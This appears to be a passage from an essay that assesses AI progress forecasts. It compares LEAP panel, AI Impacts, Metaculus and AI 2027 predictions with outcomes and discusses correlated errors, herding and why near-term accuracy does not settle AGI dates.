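LEAP's questions also need careful reading because some ask respondents to predict the panel's own verdict. One question about 2030 asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, which is different from the scenario's probability. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its account of this question after publishing *Introducing LEAP*.

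### Near-term forecasts that were too slow

LEAP also asks about results that arrive within a year or two, so its members' forecasts can be compared with events. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, makes this comparison in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that experts also underestimated it, but by less.

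| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
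| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The programming question comes from a set on AI research and development, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd's forecasts were higher than those of most of the panel, so he missed the first two results by less than they did.

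Time horizons allow the closest comparison between the panel and a formal model. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. To reach the 3.4 hours the experts forecast for the end of the year, it would have to double about every seven months, which is close to the trend since 2019. Earlier that month, Kokotajlo had put the current doubling time at four months. At that pace, the horizon would reach about 6.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, a measurement of Claude Mythos Preview already showed most of the growth the panel expected for the year.

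The experts' longer-term forecast is harder to explain. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028, but a horizon that kept doubling every seven months would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. Either the experts expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, or they did not work out what their short-term forecast implied.

Todd finds that the heads of AI companies were the only forecasters who were mostly too optimistic, and that they were only slightly so. He suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on surveys of AI researchers, notes that LEAP's median expert expects much less progress than these executives do.

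Todd's ranking has limits. He is scoring a panel he belongs to, and most of his questions concern mathematics, programming and revenue, where progress has been unusually fast. Most forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and he agrees that they were right. The misses are also related, because several of them result from the same faster trend in AI ability.

The surprises have changed the panel's long-run views only modestly. In 2025 and 2026, LEAP asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

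### AI researchers and Metaculus

The AI Impacts surveys, the source of the 2047 and 2116 dates discussed at the start, began in 2016. The latest round took place in December 2024 but was not published until September 2026. The table shows when the pooled answers reach a 50% chance.

| Survey | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Machines better and cheaper at every occupation |
|---|---|---|
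| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The date for tasks has moved earlier in every round, but the date for occupations moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022 before moving earlier. Grace and colleagues also asked about 18 narrower, specific tasks in both 2016 and 2023, and researchers gave later dates for 15 of them in 2023.

The form of the question has a large effect on the forecasts. Half the respondents named the year by which an event would have a 50% chance of happening. The others gave its probability by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. In 2023, machines that are better than humans at every task were 17 years away according to the first group's answers and 34 years away according to the second's. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers. The effect also appeared in 2016 and 2022, so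 a change between survey rounds is more informative than any single date.

Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts also have to use judgement when they combine the answers, both in fitting a continuous curve to each person's few answers and in merging the curves.

In the latest round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues, and analysed 1,580 responses. Portfolio reports that this sample probably underrepresents researchers at frontier companies, because those companies publish less and less at such venues.

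These researchers' forecasts of near-term results have also been too late. According to 80,000 Hours, in 2022 they did not expect AI to write simple Python code until about 2027, but it could certainly do so by 2024. In the December 2024 survey, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd reports that AI appears to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, though mathematicians have not yet validated the result. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

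Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from its users, has moved much further. In 2020 its median date for AGI was 50 years away. By February 2026 the median was 2033, with a 25% chance by 2029. Both dates were two years later than they had been a year before. 80,000 Hours criticises the definition behind these forecasts for including robotic skills, which many kinds of office work don't need, and for not requiring long independent projects or original scientific ideas.

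In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues compared AI researchers' survey estimate of 2047 with prediction markets and compute-based models, whose central estimates were in the 2030s. Part of the gap arose because the survey was by then more than two years old. Differing definitions account for some of the rest.

### How AI 2027 scored

A detailed scenario is easier to grade than a single date. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project compared the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. For each quantity, the group measured the actual pace of progress as a percentage of the predicted pace, and the overall figure was about 65%. The group also judged that most of the scenario's descriptive predictions were on schedule.

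The figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about compute, so the group first averaged within categories and then across them. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%. Todd, drawing on a later update by the same group, puts the pace at 70% to 90%. The group graded its own scenario in every case, but it published the individual predictions and results for others to check.

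At 65% of the pace, progress that takes 12 months in the scenario takes about 18. In the scenario, AI goes from automating programming to far surpassing people during 2027. If the 65% pace held, this period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expected growth in compute and staff to slow, and its model put the period between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Revenue has been higher than in the scenario, where the leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year that month.

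### Forecasters who move together

The company FutureSearch collected repeated forecasts from fifteen well-known people and groups, including Kokotajlo, Amodei, Hassabis, Cotra and Metaculus. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) plots their medians for AI that does most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Its author admits that some of the forecasters' definitions fit this description only loosely.

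Several of these forecasters, including Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei and Metaculus, moved their forecasts later during 2025. Only Todd moved earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed a forecast moved it earlier.

Much of this apparently strong agreement rests on the same evidence. In April, the AI Futures Project gave four reasons for its earlier dates, three of which came from METR's time horizons. It calls the trend in those horizons the best single piece of evidence on when AI will automate programming. Other forecasters also follow METR's results, and the FutureSearch comparison links the earlier dates to rapid progress at Anthropic. If METR's tasks exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary work, many forecasts are too early for the same reason.

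A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of a crowd. If every pair of forecasters has errors with correlation ρ, then

equivalent number of independent forecasters = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the errors of fifteen forecasters have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, an invented but plausible value, their average is about as accurate as the average of two independent forecasters. Adding a hundred more forecasters with the same correlation would not raise that equivalent number above two.

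Herding adds to the correlation. Forecasters read one another's work, and someone whose date is far from the rest may move closer without learning anything new about AI. Published medians can't show how much this happens, because forecasters produce the same pattern whether they copy each other or respond separately to the same news. Asking forecasters to write down their dates before they see anyone else's would help.

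The FutureSearch comparison also remarks that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way they will move next, though its author admits to having a fair idea. Having such an idea isn't necessarily a mistake, because only the average expected revision has to be zero. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2032 a 40% chance, and thinks the coming year's news is 80% likely to raise this to 45% and 20% likely to cut it to 20%. The average is still 40%, even though they will probably move up.

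Median dates also move later simply because time passes. If AGI has the same chance of arriving every year and the median is ten years away, the median will still be ten years away after a year without AGI, so the date will be one year later. This effect might account for half of Metaculus's two-year shift.

A long run of surprises in one direction is more worrying. Todd says his own forecasts missed because in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old and new trends. That was reasonable at first, but anyone who kept doing it would have forecast too little progress each time. He believes he had corrected the mistake by the end of 2025.

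### Why good short-term forecasts do not validate an AGI date

There is not yet an AGI forecast that people agree has come true, and researchers disagree about whether AGI already exists. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, defining AGI by its ability to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed and another 43.7% expected it within five years, but 52.4% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% must therefore have thought both that AGI needed such a breakthrough and that it already existed or would arrive within five years.

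As with Aschenbrenner's forecasts, accurate short-term predictions support the assumed growth rate but not the assumed threshold for AGI. Two forecasters might both expect METR's 50% time horizon to keep doubling every four months from 16 hours in March 2026, but one thinks AGI needs a horizon of a working month and the other thinks it needs a hundred working years. They will make the same predictions for next year's models and get the same scores, yet the first expects AGI in spring 2027 and the second in autumn 2030. Until the first date passes, benchmark results can't show which of them is more likely to be right.

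An expert's bad short-term forecasts are more informative if the expert's AGI date depended on them. An expert who chose 2050 because AI seemed to be improving slowly now has a reason to choose an earlier year. Another expert may have chosen 2050 because tests of programming and mathematics leave out most of what professionals do. That expert can accept every result in the table above without changing the date.
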